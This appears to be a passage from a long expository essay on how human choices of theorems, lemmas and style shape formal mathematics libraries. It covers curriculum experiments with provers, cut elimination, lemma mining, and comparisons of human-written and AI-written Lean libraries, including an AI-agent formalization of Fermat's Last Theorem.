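In *LeanAgent*, Kumarappan, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind with whole Lean projects instead of single theorems. LeanAgent includes a retriever, a network that suggests which earlier lemmas might help with a goal. They started with a retriever already trained on Mathlib and trained it further on one project after another.

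To order the projects, Kumarappan and colleagues gave a theorem whose proof has $S$ steps a complexity of $e^S$. They called a theorem easy if its complexity was in the lowest third of all theorems with proofs, and they started with the project that had the most easy theorems. The exponential makes no difference here, since ranking by $S$ would select the same theorems. Counting easy theorems, instead of using their share of each project, tends to put large projects first. Because $S$ is the length of an existing proof, the order still depends on how people proved the theorems.

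They compared this order with one based on popularity, measured by each project's number of stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Their basic measure was recall, the share of the lemmas needed at a proof step that appeared among the retriever's top ten suggestions. The table gives the average drop in recall on earlier projects as training continued, so lower numbers are better.

| Training method | Most easy theorems first | Most popular first |
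|---|---|---|
| Newest project only | 0.85 | 6.53 |
| Newest project only, with protected weights | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| All projects so far | 4.06 | 10.50 |
| All projects so far, with protected weights | 3.80 | 11.44 |

"Protected weights" is a technique that resists changes to the parts of the network that mattered most for earlier projects. The retriever forgot less with the easy-first order under all four methods, so order can matter to a learner. But the experiment's 14 projects can be ordered in about 87 billion ways, and Kumarappan and colleagues tried two. Without random orders for comparison, we can't tell whether the easy-first order was unusually good or the popular-first order unusually bad.

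The effect on proving theorems is less certain. Kumarappan and colleagues tested LeanAgent on statements from 23 projects that their authors had left without proofs. LeanAgent proved 155 of them. A version of its starting model trained on all the projects at once proved 133, and the starting model without further training proved 127.

Some of LeanAgent's lead may come from having more attempts. During training, it proved 14 of 29 exercises from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, while the version that trained on everything at once proved 16. LeanAgent overtook that version by proving seven more in a second attempt after training. On 406 competition-style problems, it led by 99 to 85 without a second attempt, but it had just trained on that collection, while the other version had seen it mixed in with everything else.

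LeanAgent's experiment did not change the order within each project, and neither DeepHOL Zero nor rlCoP compared a library's own order with a shuffled one. Shuffling a library changes both when the learner meets each theorem and which earlier results it may use to prove it. A fair test would change only the training order and let each proof use exactly the results available at that point in the original library. If human order is a good curriculum, training in that order should work better than training in random orders. The test could also compare human order with a simple rule, such as shortest proofs first.

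### Eighty million statements from a million problems

AlphaProof, whose solution to a competition problem Venkatesh compared with a human one, learned to find proofs in Lean through trial and error, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A program produced its training statements by translating about one million human-written problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to a DAIR.AI summary of the paper. A press summary from Nature Asia puts the number of statements at 80 million, which is more than 300 times the number of theorems in Mathlib and more than any community could have written by hand.

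Each original problem therefore led to about 80 formal statements on average. Translation can vary the wording, and mistranslation can produce statements nobody intended, but the subjects and kinds of question still come from the people who set the problems, and would even if all 80 million statements were renamed.

In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) equated the combined score with a silver medal.

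People also wrote those six problems, and every other result here comes from tests on statements that people chose. Bansal's test theorems came from the same library as the training theorems, as did Kaliszyk's. A prover that trains on human statements and then proves more of them may have become better at proof in general, or better at proving the kinds of things people state. Telling these apart would require training one copy of a prover on a human list and another on a list of equal size and difficulty that no person selected, then testing both on both kinds of theorem. Provers that start from bare axioms, with no human list, provide part of that comparison.

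## Removing lemmas by cut elimination and recovering them

The provers in the last section learned from lists that included many small lemmas, because people divide large proofs into pieces. To hide that division, one can inline the lemmas, replacing each use of a lemma with a copy of its proof. Logicians have studied this operation since the 1930s. It always works in principle, but the result can be too large to write down. A program can also sometimes recover the lemmas.

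### Eliminating one claim

Logicians write Γ ⊢ A when the statement A follows from the assumptions Γ. The cut rule is

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash A \qquad \Delta, A \vdash C}{\Gamma, \Delta \vdash C}.$$

If A follows from Γ, and C follows from Δ together with A, then C follows from Γ and Δ. The intermediate claim A doesn't appear in the conclusion. In Lean, the tactic `have` makes a cut, as in this example, adapted from Aryal's *Studying proof data with proof theory*:

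```lean
theorem two_steps {x y z : Nat} (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) :
    x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

The proof first establishes the claim `hxz`, that `x ≤ z`, and then concludes that `x ≤ z + 1`. Lean turns these tactics into a proof term equivalent to

```lean
(fun hxz => Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz) (Nat.le_trans hxy hyz)
```

This is a function that turns any proof of `x ≤ z` into a proof of the theorem, applied to one such proof. To eliminate the cut, we put that proof in the place where the function uses `hxz`:

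```lean
Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hxy hyz)
```

In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that every derivation in standard first-order logic can be rewritten without cuts. His procedure moves each cut back through the derivation until it meets the steps that built the cut's claim and the steps that took it apart. If the claim is "B and D", one side has proved B and D separately and the other uses them separately, so a cut on B and a cut on D can replace the original cut. These claims are simpler, and repeating the process eventually removes every cut.

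Every statement in the derivation that cut elimination produces is part of the conclusion or of the assumptions, apart from the terms that replace variables. A lemma about a concept that occurs in neither therefore disappears. Cut elimination thus gives a stronger guarantee than renaming can that human choices are hidden.

### How large a proof becomes

Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts*, illustrate the cost with a chain of lemmas. Suppose that an object a has some property P, and that P passes from every x to f(x). To show that f⁸(a), the result of applying f eight times, has the property, we could apply the rule eight times. We could also build up to it:

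1. P passes from x to f²(x), by using the rule twice.
2. P passes from x to f⁴(x), by using the first lemma twice.
3. f⁸(a) has P, by using the second lemma twice.

This takes six uses instead of eight. With n levels, 2n uses are enough to reach the result of applying f $2^n$ times, whereas every cut-free proof must apply the rule $2^n$ times. For n = 20 that is 40 uses against 1,048,576, and for n = 100 it is 200 against more than $10^{30}$.

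The unwrapped lengths of `times4`, `times16` and `times256` grew in the same way, because each function applies the previous one twice. Hetzl and colleagues compare the short proof to binary notation and the long one to counting with tally marks.

Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed that the growth can be much faster than this. There are theorems with proofs of length about n whose shortest cut-free proofs have a length of about $2_n$, where

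$$2_0 = 1, \qquad 2_{k+1} = 2^{2_k}.$$

The sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next number has 19,729 digits. No tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the growth in proof size for all n.

Such growth comes from lemmas that operate on other lemmas. For example, the operation "do it twice" turns one step into two. Applying it to itself gives an operation that turns one step into four. Three copies in a row give 16 steps, and four give 65,536. In a proof, each copy has to be a lemma about a more complicated kind of statement. Substituting one of these lemmas where the proof applies it creates a new cut, and eliminating that cut makes more copies.

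In his 1984 paper "Don't Eliminate Cut", George Boolos argued that lemmas can be eliminated in principle but not in practice. As Aryal recounts, Boolos gave an inference that can be derived in a few pages with a handful of lemmas, but whose derivation without cuts would not fit in the physical universe.

### Inline claims, named lemmas and definitions

A person who sets out to inline a library could do any of three things to it, with very different effects.

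| Operation | What it replaces | How much it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Removing inline claims | Each `have` inside a proof | Usually little in Mathlib, but a factor of $2^{300}$ or more in some proofs |
| Inlining named lemmas | Each citation of a lemma | About a factor of 2 for a project's own lemmas, and vastly more down to the axioms |
| Unfolding definitions | Each defined term, in statements as well as proofs | Contributes to Mathlib's largest unwrapped length, about $10^{104}$ |

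After the cut elimination in `two_steps`, the proof still cites `Nat.le_trans` and `Nat.le_succ_of_le`. These citations are logically cuts too, but the lemmas serve the whole library and have proofs that cite further lemmas. When Aryal inlined only lemmas from the same project as the proof, the median project in Mathlib grew by a factor of about $2^{1.1}$, or 2.1. The corresponding factor for OpenAI's released library of AI-written mathematics was about $2^{1.5}$, or 2.8.

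Inlining everything down to the axioms can make a proof far longer. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (Wernhard, 2026) gives the example of `peano3`, the set.mm theorem that the successor of a natural number is never zero. Its proof has 3,647 steps if we count each distinct piece once, and $2.53 \times 10^{22}$ if we write out every copy.

Inlining named lemmas can also change which theorem a proof establishes. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (Wernhard and Zombori, 2025) reports that about a third of the theorems in set.mm have proofs that use some hypothesis more than once. Every use must be of the same statement. After inlining, each use has its own copy of the proof that supplied the hypothesis, and the copies may prove different special cases. The expanded proof therefore sometimes supports a more general theorem than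 the original did. A program that replaced each statement with the most general one its expanded proof supports would remove another human choice.

Unfolding a definition differs from both kinds of inlining because it rewrites the theorem itself. In set.mm, "φ or ψ" is defined as "if not φ, then ψ". The law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", therefore unfolds to "if not φ, then not φ", a special case of the fact that every statement implies itself. A reader would no longer see why it has a separate entry. Wernhard unfolded the definitions in set.mm's theorems of propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". This and another change of format made some theorems identical, and Wernhard kept only one copy of each.

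### When an intermediate claim saves space

Aryal measured how proofs use inline claims in 143,448 Mathlib proofs of ten or more steps. Only 17% of the proofs contain a cut, the step that introduces such a claim. The proofs use 74% of these claims once, 25% more than once, and 1% never.

Suppose that a claim's proof has size |p| and the rest of the argument uses the claim u times. Writing out all the copies takes u|p| nodes of the proof term. Stating the claim takes |p| nodes for one copy, u for the references to it and one more for introducing the name. The claim therefore saves space when $u|p| > |p| + u + 1$, or equivalently when

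$$(u-1)\,|p| > u+1.$$

If a claim's proof has 10 nodes and the argument uses the claim three times, copying the proof at each use takes 30 nodes, while naming the claim takes 14. Naming a claim used twice shortens the argument only if the claim's proof has at least four nodes. For a claim used three times, the minimum is three nodes. Naming a claim used only once always makes the argument longer because there are no repeated copies to save. For example, naming `hxz` in `two_steps` adds two nodes.

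By this rule, about three quarters of Mathlib's inline claims make their proofs longer. People presumably write them because stating intermediate results makes an argument easier to write and follow. A program that deleted them to save space would remove something that helps human readers. Still, single-use claims don't show that a person wrote the proof, because the figure in OpenAI's library is even higher, at 82%.

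Authors can also miss opportunities to save space. To measure this, Aryal eliminated every cut and then had a program name each repeated piece that was worth naming. Let S be the size of a proof without cuts, A its size with the best selection from the author's own cuts, and G its size with the program's. The share of the available compression that authors realize is

$$\frac{\sum \log_2(S/A)}{\sum \log_2(S/G)},$$

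where both sums run over all the proofs in a library. If a library consisted of one proof with S = 100, A = 80 and G = 64, the author would have realized half of the compression, because the program's version saves a factor of 1.25 twice over and the author's saves it once.

| Library | Proofs with a cut | Proofs larger with their cuts than without | Compression realized | Compression realized, no automation |
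|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 17% | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 33% | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 47% | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| AI-written sphere packing project | 54% | 50% | 14% | 33% |

The OpenAI figures come from 96 projects chosen at random from 524. The human research projects, which formalize Carleson's theorem and the eversion of the sphere, are a fairer comparison than Mathlib, whose contributors shorten and polish proofs before accepting them. Even these less polished projects realize about twice as large a share of the available compression as OpenAI's.

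The last column covers only proofs that call no automation, meaning tactics that search for part of a proof. Such tactics can write the same argument into the proof term many times, and the author can't name pieces of their output. For example, Mathlib proves that a matrix connected with the symmetry group E₈ has determinant 1. Without cuts, the proof has 561,653 nodes. Naming repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052, but the author's own claims don't shorten it at all. Leaving out automation narrows the gap between Mathlib and OpenAI's library but doesn't close it.

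These are all shares of a small total. Storing every repeated piece once, even if names took up no space, would halve the size of only 2.1% of Mathlib's proofs. The new cuts that drive the enormous growth in Statman's and Orevkov's examples appear in 0.8%. Removing inline claims from most of Mathlib would therefore add little length, and it would more often remove something that helps readers follow the proof than make the proof longer.

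Aryal counts two pieces as repetitions only if they are identical, so the measurements are weak evidence about lemmas with variables, which people apply to different objects each time. In a small example from Wernhard and Zombori, a proof with 10 links between its steps shrinks to 8 links if identical pieces share one copy, and to 7 if a shared piece may also contain a blank that each use fills differently. Most mathematical lemmas have such blanks, and so do the lemmas in the chain from x to f²(x) to f⁴(x).

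### What inlining leaves behind

Inlining every lemma in a library would still leave the main theorems, the axioms and the definitions used in the theorem statements as people chose them. One would also have to delete the small lemmas from the list of theorems, since otherwise they would still show how people had divided up the work.

Some of each proof's idea may also remain in the terms that the proof substitutes for variables. Jacques Herbrand's theorem makes this precise for first-order logic, where a cut-free proof amounts to a list of special cases of the assumptions. Once we have the right list, only routine propositional reasoning is left. In the proof that sums of even numbers are even, inlining would leave the term `w1 + w2`, the number whose double is the sum.

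That term is obvious, but others show more of the author's thinking. Euclid's argument that there is always a prime larger than n can use a prime factor of n! + 1. Another well-known proof uses the numbers $2^{2^k} + 1$, no two of which share a prime factor. These expressions would probably remain after the lemmas were inlined, and a reader could tell from them which idea the author used.

The terms can also preserve patterns left by useful lemmas, though a lemma the proof never used would leave no trace. Hetzl and colleagues describe the special cases in a proof with lemmas by a small grammar, a set of rules that generates all the terms the proof will need once its lemmas are gone. For universal lemmas, which say that something holds for every x, eliminating cuts leaves the set of generated terms unchanged, as long as no step discards part of the proof.

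### Rebuilding a lemma from its traces

Hetzl and colleagues use that pattern to run cut elimination backwards. Take the proof that f⁴(a) has property P by applying the rule four times, at a, f(a), f²(a) and f³(a). Their method proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the four terms.
2. Look for a smaller description of them. Here they are x and f(x), with x first equal to a and then to f²(a).
3. Write down a lemma for this grouping. After removing parts that don't involve x, it says that P passes from x to f(x) and from f(x) to f²(x).
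4. Simplify. The two statements together imply that P passes from x to f²(x).
5. Check that the simpler lemma is enough. Using it at a and at f²(a) gives the result, so the program can build a new proof around it.

For f⁸(a), the same method produces both lemmas of the human-style chain. For the whole family of examples, it turns cut-free proofs whose length grows like $2^n$ into proofs whose length grows linearly in n. The method takes no human lemmas as input. It finds the chain because the chain describes the terms compactly.

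Other test cases also led to lemmas that a person might state. From a proof that six ones add up to six, the program extracted the lemma that x + 1 is the successor of x, and the new proof had 56% as many steps as the original. In another case, a point could move one square right or one square up, and the proof showed that it could get from the corner of a grid to a position eight squares along the diagonal. The program extracted the lemma that the point can move two squares along the diagonal, which shortened the proof to 53% of its original length.

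There may be candidates other than the original lemma. In the demonstration by Hetzl and colleagues, the program found 693 groupings of the terms for a chain of nine steps, and one of the smallest led to a lemma that takes three steps at once. An author might have preferred a lemma that takes two, or no lemma at all. Hetzl and colleagues prove that some grouping leads back to a proof that uses its lemmas at the same places as the original, but the program has to guess which one, and the lemmas may be worded differently.

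These examples were small and came from families that Hetzl and colleagues had built into their software, so they don't show how often the method would recover lemmas from a real library. The method also finds only universal lemmas. Shortening a proof by more than a single exponential requires lemmas that mix "for every" with "there is", such as "for every x there is a larger y". Leitsch and Lettmann (2016) study such lemmas in *The problem of Pi_2-cut-introduction*. They observe that cut-free proofs hardly ever occur in ordinary mathematics, though automated provers produce many of them.

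### Selecting lemmas by a formula

In *Lemma Mining over HOL Light*, Kaliszyk and Urban applied a simpler rule to a much larger body of proofs. The core library of HOL Light has 1,984 named theorems, and their proofs contain 1,987,781 distinct statements. People had named about one statement in a thousand. Kaliszyk and Urban suspected that some of these choices were based on tradition or aesthetics rather than on what would best organize the library.

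They tried several scores for deciding which other statements deserved names. In their strictest test, the most successful was

$$Q = \frac{U \cdot D}{S^2}.$$

Here D is the number of routes from the statement down through its proof to axioms or named theorems, and U is the number of routes from it up to the named theorems that depend on it. A high D means that the statement would be laborious to prove again, and a high U means that many arguments use it. S is the number of symbols in the statement. If U = 6, D = 20 and S = 10, the score is 1.2. Doubling S would reduce the score to 0.3, so the program is less likely to choose a statement that joins two facts with "and". After naming the best statement, the program recalculates the scores, because routes now stop at the new name and neighbouring statements score lower.

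The score uses no names or human judgments of importance, so renaming the library would not affect it. But it depends on which theorems already have names and on human proofs, because every candidate comes from one.

Kaliszyk and Urban tested whether the extra lemmas helped automatic provers. A lemma from a theorem's own proof may be nearly the theorem itself, so including such lemmas can overstate the benefit. With them, the provers solved 77.9% of the core library's theorems, up from 65.4%. In the strictest test, Kaliszyk and Urban used only lemmas from earlier proofs and chose them without looking at anything later. The success rate on a sample of every tenth theorem then rose from 61.7% to 64.8%, or by about six theorems. The human selection had left out some useful lemmas, but adding them made only a modest difference.

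Another score divides the length of a statement's longest chain of inferences by the statement's size. They used it to search the library of Flyspeck, the project that formalized a proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. Flyspeck's proofs contain almost 98 million distinct statements. The associative law for addition, the distributive law and the fact that 1 is greater than 0 ranked near the top. People single out these facts too, and the high scores are evidence that their choice wasn't arbitrary. A rule for adding numerals in HOL Light's binary notation also ranked highly, and it is useful because of how the software represents numbers.

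Both cut introduction and lemma mining start from an existing proof of a theorem that someone chose. Wernhard instead gave a program only the three axioms of propositional logic from set.mm and a rule for drawing conclusions from them. The program generated proofs in a systematic order and produced 554 of the 1,374 human theorems in the test set. Wernhard then had it adopt a formula as a lemma if the formula's proof helped compress the proofs it had already generated, and gave it some general-purpose building blocks that make proofs more compact. With these additions, the program produced another 180 human theorems.

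This is better evidence that compression explains some human choices, since the program had no human proofs to compress. But the 554 theorems it found first are a reason to read such results cautiously, because many statements in propositional logic are short, and a systematic search reaches them whether or not anyone finds them useful. Wernhard also focused on how many human theorems the program would find, not on how few others it would generate. A rule that produces most human lemmas among a great many other theorems explains much less about human selection than one that produces few others.

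Supplying the generated lemmas to the provers Vampire and leanCoP still raised their success rates on the human theorems, from 74% to 94% for Vampire and from 7% to 44% for leanCoP.

### Learning where people put their lemmas

REFACTOR, the network that recovered 19.6% of held-back lemmas from set.mm, takes the opposite approach and learns from human examples. To make one example, Zhou and colleagues took the proof of the theorem `mp1i`, which uses the lemma `a1i` (if φ is true, then ψ implies φ), and replaced that use with the proof of `a1i`. They made 124,294 examples this way from many pairs of theorems, after limiting the most common lemmas, and trained the network to mark the inserted steps.

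None of the lemmas in the test were targets during training, so the network could not succeed by memorizing them. An answer counted as correct only if the network classified every step in the expanded proof correctly. The smallest network did this for 2.3% of the test proofs and the largest for 19.6%, which suggests that a larger one might do better.

The task is easier than recovering lemmas from a fully inlined library, because Zhou and colleagues expanded only one use of one lemma at a time, and all the surrounding steps still cited human lemmas by name.

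They also compared REFACTOR with a program that extracts the most frequent patterns. Of the 1,923 patterns it extracted, 1.7% were theorems of set.mm. That figure is a share of extracted patterns, while the 19.6% is a share of test proofs, so the two aren't directly comparable. But the low share suggests that frequency alone is a poor guide to what people name.

Some of the network's wrong answers were valid theorems missing from the library. Together with 16 found by running the network on the original human proofs, they brought the total to 1,923 new theorems. Zhou and colleagues then rewrote the library to use the new theorems wherever they fitted, but only 684 were used. The 16 from human proofs were used 11,736 times, an average of 733.5 each, though one of them accounted for 8,594 of those uses. People had evidently repeated a few short patterns thousands of times without naming them,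 so saving space can't have been their only concern.

Training the prover Holophrasm on the rewritten library increased the number of test theorems it proved from 557 to 632, out of 2,720. With lemmas from a compression method, it proved 566. Of the 632 proofs, 31% used at least one of the new theorems, and together they used 141 different ones. The network had therefore learned to propose theorems that help a prover, which is more useful than reproducing the exact boundaries of human lemmas.

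But its success is weaker evidence about why people choose their lemmas than a compression rule's success would be. A model trained on thousands of human lemmas can learn any regularity in them, including habits of style and conventions peculiar to Metamath. The 19.6% shows that some regularity exists, but it doesn't show that a program without human examples would put lemma boundaries in the same places.

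The network also relied heavily on the text of the proofs. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the formulas and the names of the cited theorems, leaving only the shape of the proof, it recovered no lemmas, while a network of the same size with that text recovered 13.3%. Renaming removes less information, because it keeps the formulas but makes their symbols arbitrary, so a network might still recover some lemmas from a renamed library. But training it would require examples of where people put lemmas. A library whose lemmas had all been inlined would contain none, so the examples would have to come from another human library.

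## Proof style in human-written and AI-written Lean libraries

AI-written libraries show that mathematics can be divided into lemmas in other ways, which REFACTOR's success did not settle. During 2026, AI systems wrote Lean libraries several times the size of Mathlib. Where one of these libraries differs from Mathlib and Lean still accepts it, neither logic nor Lean required the choice Mathlib's contributors made. Similarities to Mathlib are harder to interpret, because the models learned from human mathematics and their libraries build on Mathlib.

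### Six libraries measured against Mathlib

Asher and Pellegrino compared six libraries with Mathlib. They call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even when AI tools drafted some of it, and AI-written if AI systems write it with little or no line-by-line human review. CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics) are human-written. The AI-written libraries are FormalFrontier, a collection of 44 libraries based on textbooks and research papers; Tau Ceti, which is nearly three times as long as Mathlib; CSLib Frontier, which builds on CSLib; and Atlas, from Meta.

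| Library | Inline claims per theorem | Instances among declarations | Private declarations | Theorems with three or more explicit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.21 | 10.7% | 1.1% | 23% |
| CSLib | 0.31 | 6.2% | 4.1% | 24% |
| PhysLib | 0.64 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 31% |
| FormalFrontier (AI) | 0.81 | 2.7% | 17.2% | 54% |
| Tau Ceti (AI) | 0.89 | 3.2% | 14.0% | 44% |
| CSLib Frontier (AI) | 1.61 | 0.8% | 18.7% | 44% |
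| Atlas (AI) | 3.22 | 1.2% | 37.1% | 47% |
| Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs | 0.89 | 6.4% | 3.3% | 19% |

The median proof length ranges from 22 to 49 tokens across the AI-written libraries and from 10 to 17 across the human-written ones, including Mathlib. AI-written proofs also state new facts inline more often, 12 to 21 times per hundred tactic steps compared with 6 to 8 in human-written proofs.

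These choices affect anyone who wants to build on a library. No other proof can cite an inline claim, so the next person who needs that fact has to prove it again. Marking a declaration `private` has a similar effect, because no other file can use it. An instance records that an object has a general structure. Once someone registers the integers as a ring, for example, Lean can apply any theorem about rings to them without users having to supply the ring structure themselves.

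The theorem on even numbers shows what explicit arguments do:

```lean
theorem even_plus_even {a b : Nat} (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b)
```

The braces make `a` and `b` implicit. Lean can work out `a` from `ha`, a proof that `a` is even, so a user only has to write `even_plus_even ha hb`. With round brackets throughout, the user would have to write `even_plus_even a b ha hb`.

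Renaming doesn't change these habits, since they consist of keywords, brackets and how proofs are divided. A program could delete `private` or turn brackets into braces and adjust every use. Replacing inline claims with lemmas would be harder, because it requires deciding which claims should become lemmas.

Some of these differences are within Mathlib's own variation. The share of instances ranges from 2.2% to 27.4% across Mathlib's 26 top-level areas, and FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti fall within that range. But all four AI-written libraries fall outside the range of Mathlib's areas for private declarations and explicit arguments. Asher and Pellegrino didn't control for subject, but CSLib and CSLib Frontier cover the same subject, and their median proofs have 12 and 34 tokens, respectively.

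Asher and Pellegrino also measured each library's distance from Mathlib, on a scale where 1 is the distance of a typical Mathlib area from the rest of Mathlib. The human-written libraries scored 1.5 and 1.9 on proofs, and the AI-written ones scored 2.9 to 3.2. The two groups overlapped on the form of statements, where Tau Ceti, at 0.79, was closer to Mathlib than a typical area is to the rest.

The archive in the last row of the table is the main difficulty for any conclusion about AI. Mathlib's contributors write and review its proofs but keep them outside the main library, since nobody is expected to build on them. These proofs contain as many inline claims per theorem as Tau Ceti does. An author who wants one result rather than reusable parts has little reason to turn each step into a lemma, and this seems to hold for people as well as models. But the archive follows Mathlib's habits on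 instances, private declarations and explicit arguments, so writing for a single result can't explain the differences in those.

Purpose probably doesn't explain all the inline claims either. In every library, theorems that other declarations use contain more inline claims than unused theorems (3.47 against 2.17 in Atlas, and 0.28 against 0.09 in Mathlib). If the claims came only from proofs of final results, we would expect the opposite.

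### Comparing proof steps without names

Measurements of source code depend heavily on vocabulary. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal trained a small language model on Mathlib's code and measured how badly it predicted other code. Its loss was 5.15 bits per token on parts of Mathlib it hadn't seen and 7.00 on OpenAI's library. Differences in naming accounted for 76% of the gap.

Aryal therefore turned to proof terms and reduced each step to what the study calls a gesture. Suppose a proof has established that a = b and that b = c, and concludes that a = c by the lemma `Eq.trans`. To get the gesture, Aryal's program erases the names of the hypotheses, cuts every statement down to its main symbol, and records whether the proof uses each hypothesis never, once or more than once. Leaving out the usage labels, the step becomes

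$$\texttt{Eq.trans}(=, =) \Rightarrow\ =$$

whatever a, b and c are. The lemma's name remains as a label. Replacing it with `d77` in both libraries would not change how often the gesture occurs, so the comparison would come out the same after consistent renaming.

A project's mix of gestures is the share of its steps that each gesture takes up. Aryal compared the mixes of 96 OpenAI projects with those of Mathlib and found a difference of 280 bits, on a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. Because any two samples differ somewhat, Aryal also drew random sets of 96 projects from Mathlib and compared them with the rest of it, which gave about 49 bits.

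| Steps compared | OpenAI from Mathlib (bits) | Mathlib samples from the rest (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 280 | 49 | 5.8 |
| Each call to automation reduced to one step | 182 | 49 | 3.7 |
| Rewriting reduced as well | 191 | 56 | 3.4 |
| Automation and rewriting removed | 220 | 56 | 3.9 |

The lower rows deal with the effect of tools. The output of automated tactics, such as `omega` for integer arithmetic, makes up 32% of the gestures in OpenAI's library and 9% in Mathlib. Reducing each call to a single step removes about a third of the distance. The same correction brings the human research projects from 1.8 times their own baseline down to 1.1, which is within the range of chance. After allowing for tools, then, people who formalize a single big theorem use much the same mix of steps as Mathlib, and OpenAI's model does not. (The human sample is small, with 11 compiled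 projects from two efforts.)

Some habits that could be mistaken for signs of AI are also common in human research code. About 8% of OpenAI's theorems rely unusually heavily on evaluating numerals to finish an argument, compared with 0.6% in Mathlib and 11% in the human research projects. Unused hypotheses make up 8% of hypotheses in a typical Mathlib project, 12% in OpenAI's and 14% in the human research projects. The clearest exception is a call to integer arithmetic in the middle of a chain of equations. About 6.3% of OpenAI's theorems score unusually high on this, compared with 0.5% in the human research projects.

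The gesture comparison doesn't control for subject. With automation and rewriting excluded, the largest remaining difference is that OpenAI's proofs contain more chains of inequalities, as would any library with more estimates. Aryal did control for subject when comparing the text, and OpenAI's typical project was harder for the model to predict than Mathlib's in all 17 areas that the two libraries share. But most of that gap comes from names, so the result doesn't show whether the steps also differ within a subject.

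### Euclid's theorems proved again

A study of ordinary written proofs avoids the problem of subject by having models prove theorems that already have a human proof. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, gave three models the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order. Each proof could cite only the definitions, postulates, common notions and propositions that came before it. They then compared the citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition. If A and B are the sets of items that two proofs cite, their similarity is

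$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of about 0.68 with each other and 0.37 with Heath. About 40% of the models' citations went to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's.

Part of this comes from what each proof lists as a citation. If Heath's proof cites three propositions, and a model follows the same argument but also lists two definitions that Heath left unstated, the similarity is only 3/5. An AI judge, with experts checking some of its decisions, found that about two thirds of Claude Opus's proofs took Heath's route at a different level of detail, and 27% took a different route. Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route in 7% of its proofs and GPT-6 Astra in 35%, so "AI style" varies widely between models. But when the models cited earlier propositions, they tended to cite ones from further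 back than Heath did, which a habit of listing definitions wouldn't cause.

The study has only one human author for comparison. Two people working separately from Euclid's axioms might agree with each other more or less than they agree with Heath. Euclid's proofs were also very probably in the models' training data, which would make the models' proofs more like his.

### Human sources of the Fermat formalization

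In August 2026, a team of Claude agents took eleven days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has about 13 million lines, with 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas used only within their own files. OpenAI's library has 26 million lines, and the four AI-written libraries in Asher and Pellegrino's study add almost 11 million. Together these come to about 50 million lines of AI-written Lean, compared with 2.4 million in Mathlib, so a prover trained on all of it would be trained mostly on AI-written text.

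Much of that text still has human sources. According to Anthropic's announcement, the only Lean that people wrote for the Fermat run was the one-line statement of the theorem, and they guided the agents with remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents followed a published exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor of the proof that Andrew Wiles completed with Taylor's help. In outline, a counterexample to Fermat's claim would produce an unusual elliptic curve, the Frey curve. Wiles's methods show that this curve is modular, and a theorem of Kenneth Ribet then leads to a contradiction.

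Kevin Buzzard has been formalizing a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, and notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude's proof follows the 1995 version. The difference affects which theorems each project has to state. Wiles's argument starts from the prime 3 and switches to 5 when 3 doesn't work, and Claude's proof contains the same switch, which renaming wouldn't hide. The agents also adapted 106 files from human projects and took their basic definitions from Mathlib.

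The agents departed from their sources in places. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared selected parts of the proof with the papers behind them and found that some results were narrowed to Frey curves and others used different definitions. One departure was noticed only after the proof was finished. A step about Frey curves relies on Barry Mazur's work, and after a human reviewer's remark, a Claude agent checked which of his arguments the proof contained. The proof used one from 1977 instead of the 1978 argument that the agent thought people usually cite, so even this unusual choice was a human argument.

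Other features came from the tools. The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which stores statements and proofs in separate files. This probably encouraged them to keep helper lemmas next to the proof, so the ratio of about 18 local lemmas to every theorem is not necessarily an extreme case of the taste for private declarations. About 7% of the code, excluding boilerplate, came from earlier failed attempts.

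Tau Ceti requires contributors to follow Mathlib's design decisions, which were made by people. According to its project description, people also write the roadmaps for what to formalize and the criteria for review, while AI systems write and review the code. The requirement is consistent with how closely Tau Ceti's statements resemble Mathlib's, but Tau Ceti still departs from some of Mathlib's habits, such as by making 14% of its declarations private.

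### Authorship, purpose, review and tools

Much of Mathlib's style comes from its review process. According to Mathlib's published values, reviewers often ask contributors to break theorems into many small lemmas, far more than in ordinary mathematical writing, and they check the use of `private`. The document also says that many reviewers won't look at a contribution unless a person wrote it, because their time is limited and review is partly meant to teach newcomers. So AI-written code rarely goes through this process. Asher and Pellegrino's definition also sorts libraries by how people review them, so their comparison can't separate the effect of AI authorship from that of missing review.

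Aryal's text measurements indicate how strong the effect of review, or the expectation of it, might be. Human research code averaged 6.67 bits per token, much closer to OpenAI's 7.00 than to Mathlib's 5.15. But the parts of two human projects that their authors intended for Mathlib averaged 5.15, the same as Mathlib.

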